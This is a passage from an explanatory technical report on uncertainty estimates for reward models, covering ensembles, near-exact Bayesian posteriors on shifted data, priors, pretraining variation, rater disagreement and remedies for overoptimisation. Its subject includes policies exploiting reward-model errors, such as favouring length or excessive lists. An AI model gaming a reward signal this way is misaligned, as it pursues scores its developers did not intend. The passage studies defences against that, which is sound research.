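The T5 experiments are nearly three years old and used small reward models, but later studies of other networks mostly support the explanation. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), separately trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They agreed even on shifted data where their errors grew, and ensembling improved the negative log-likelihood there by less than 3%. *Position* (2025) describes an artificial regression problem in which regularisation kept an ensemble from learning the true function in one region. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low there, and its error was counted as noise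 in the data.

Results are less uniform when the training data contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only during training. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), ensemble members disagreed strongly on one image dataset with shortcuts, but on another they agreed more as training continued. Disagreement can therefore reveal a data bias if other features explain the labels equally well and some members rely on those. It would not reveal the preference for length in the example, because the raters do choose by length.

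### Near-exact posteriors on shifted data

Researchers have also tested how a network behaves when its posterior is nearly exact. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, the experimenters ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They then compared cheaper methods with this reference, using a ResNet-20 network and both ordinary and corrupted images. Agreement is the share of images on which a method and the reference choose the same class:

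| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Agreement, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Best of the cheaper samplers | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single network, SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

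The first row shows the agreement between one run of the reference sampler and two other runs. The diagonal Gaussian was further from the reference than the ensemble or any of the samplers that use less compute. Yet the Gaussian was 4.5 points more accurate than the reference on corrupted images, where the reference did no better than a single ordinary network.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to weights that the training data do not determine. In the MNIST digits, some pixels near the border are zero in every training image. A first-layer weight on such a pixel never affects the training loss, so its exact posterior equals its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls the weight to zero. If noise later brightens the pixel, it has no effect on the ordinary network, but each network sampled from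 the posterior multiplies it by a random weight.

Averaging many samples doesn't cancel this effect. Suppose a ReLU unit's other inputs add up to zero, the border pixel takes the value 3 and its weight has a standard normal prior. The ordinary network's unit outputs 0. The sampled units output 0 half the time and a positive number otherwise, so their average output is about 1.2.

The same thing happens along any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, for example if two features are always equal. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the near-exact posterior for ResNet-20 was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for ordinary training, even though the posterior was more than 5 points better on the original images.

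In a reward model, the random scores could be a useful warning, but the size of their variance comes from the prior. The average score can also be wrong, though this problem doesn't arise with a Laplace approximation on a linear final layer, where the average equals the ordinary score. Short fine-tuning with IVON at a large λ keeps the weight variances far below the prior's, which limits the error in the average score but also weakens the warning.

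A specialised method also detected unfamiliar images better than a near-exact posterior. It measures an image's distance from the training data in the network's feature space. In separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, it reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.881 for the reference posterior and 0.853 for the ensemble, both using prediction confidence. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10 more closely. There the method scored 0.882 and the posterior 0.857.

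#### Better priors

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that is narrow in directions where the training inputs don't vary. For the first-layer weights, its covariance matrix is

a · C + ε · I,

where C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The new prior made the sampled posteriors more accurate on most kinds of shifted data and often brought them close to deep ensembles. It did not solve the problem completely. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, ordinary training still did better. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 was less reliable, because it helped with some kinds of noise but did worse on several other corruptions.

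This prior could make pessimistic rewards less effective. It stabilises predictions by keeping the weights on unfamiliar features close to zero in every sample. In the example with two weights that share their data, the exact variance at (1, −1) is 2. If the training inputs varied only along (1, 1), the new prior would reduce that variance to 2ε. The score would be more stable, but its variance would no longer show that the comparisons contain no evidence about this input.

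### Pretrained weights treated as certain

A LoRA posterior covers only uncertainty about the fine-tuning. Another pretrained model might represent the same responses differently, which could lead to different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this variation is substantial, and they note that methods that account only for uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons leave it out.

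Suppose a developer fine-tunes five pretrained models on the same comparisons and uses each to score one response relative to a fixed reference. The five posterior means are 3.1, 2.4, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and each posterior has a variance of 0.05. The variance of the means is 0.94, and adding the 0.05 within each posterior gives a total variance of 0.99. A developer with only the first model would see a score of 3.1 and a variance of 0.05, about a twentieth of the total.

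Choosing a better starting model, which *RewardUQ* found important, doesn't reveal this uncertainty. A single Gaussian over all the weights wouldn't either, because it would miss most of the solutions that other pretraining runs reach.

Pretraining several large models is too expensive for most developers, who could instead start from published models of different families. Those models may share much of their training text, and therefore some errors. The five T5 models had the same design and were trained on text from one collection, so their disagreement probably understates the full uncertainty from pretraining.

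### Raters with different values

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one reward and treats other variation in raters' choices as noise. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a direct answer and 40% always prefer a cautious one. With enough comparisons, the reward difference converges to log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and its epistemic variance approaches zero. If a policy initially gives each answer half the time, then after optimal training at τ = 0.1 it gives the direct answer 98% of the time.

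The model would learn the same reward if every rater were unsure and chose the direct answer 60% of the time. Anonymous choices on this pair can't distinguish the two cases. The uncertainty looks aleatoric in both, although in the first case a developer could satisfy everyone by learning who prefers which answer.

Differing values can also produce choices that no single set of rewards explains. Imagine three equally large groups with these rankings:

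- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

If two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the best Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. More comparisons concentrate the posterior on these wrong probabilities. Repeated labels for the same pairs would reveal the error, because the observed frequencies would stay at two thirds.

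Binary labels also don't record how strongly a rater feels. Hahami and colleagues point out that a preference of 0.51 and one of 0.99 produce the same label. Asking raters for their confidence recovers this information, but a developer who wants to represent different values also needs to know which labels came from the same person or group.

### Disagreement in larger models

Variance estimates from practical methods may also fall as models grow, even where errors remain. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed how averaging can cause this. If single networks' predictions have a variance of 0.04, the averages of independent groups of 12 networks have a variance of 0.04/12, or about 0.0033. Comparing the group averages hides the disagreement within each group. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and found that as the groups grew, they disagreed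 less with each other and became worse at detecting house numbers.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, disagreement on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose slightly, so the uncertainties still ranked the images well even though they were smaller. An uncertainty penalty tuned on a small reward model could therefore be too weak for a large one.

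Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement by selecting ten different subnetworks from one wide network. This is consistent with hidden averaging causing the decline but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. The experiments used toy problems and image networks, and the disagreement was between separately trained networks, so disagreement under an exact posterior might not shrink in the same way.

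*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, ensemble disagreement vanishes with enough training while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. When the data don't determine a prediction, the ensemble's variance depends on the spread of the initial weights. If that spread is a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the exact posterior variance.

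*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It divides the avoidable part of a language model's loss into a visible portion, which averaging an ensemble removes, and an invisible portion, which remains. Both shrink as models grow, but the visible portion shrinks more slowly, so averaging removes a growing share of the avoidable loss. Falling disagreement therefore doesn't always mean uncertainty estimates are getting worse. However, these measurements concern text prediction, and the share could differ for responses that a policy has optimised against a reward model.

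### Which errors each remedy can reach

A partial signal can still reduce overoptimisation, as the T5 ensembles and the Laplace-LoRA penalty did, but the benefit depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of a policy's responses in a way that shows up as disagreement between weight samples, and another 0.05% in a way that all samples share. Suppose also that any overrated response wins unless a penalty removes it. If the developer selects the best of n = 16 responses, a perfect penalty on the visible errors reduces the chance of selecting an overrated one from about 16% to 0.8%. With n = 1,000, the chance is still 39% after the penalty, because the shared errors remain.

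Other remedies reach some of the errors that the penalty leaves:

| Remedy | Errors it can reach | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism based on a weight posterior | Errors on which weight settings disagree | Errors that all settings share |
| Varied pretraining | Accidents of one pretrained model | Biases in the comparisons or in shared pretraining text |
| A prior fitted to the training inputs | Erratic scores caused by features that never varied in training | Rater bias, and errors from ignoring a feature that matters |
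| A penalty on distance from the training data | Shared errors on unfamiliar responses | Errors on familiar responses |
| Fresh labels on the policy's responses | Wrong extrapolation, such as excessive lists | Biases that the raters still have |
| Labels with confidence and rater identity | Lost information about strength of preference and differing values | Mistakes that most raters make |

A distance penalty also lowers the scores of good but unusual responses. New labels avoid this because raters can approve such responses. New labels can also correct part of the length error, since raters who slightly prefer longer summaries may still reject one that is twice as long as it should be. Correcting the raters' slight preference requires different instructions, different raters or an independent check of quality.

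Active learning that chooses which responses to label by how much the weight samples disagree would miss the errors the samples share. Developers should therefore also label some of the policy's highest-scoring responses, even those whose scores vary little between samples.
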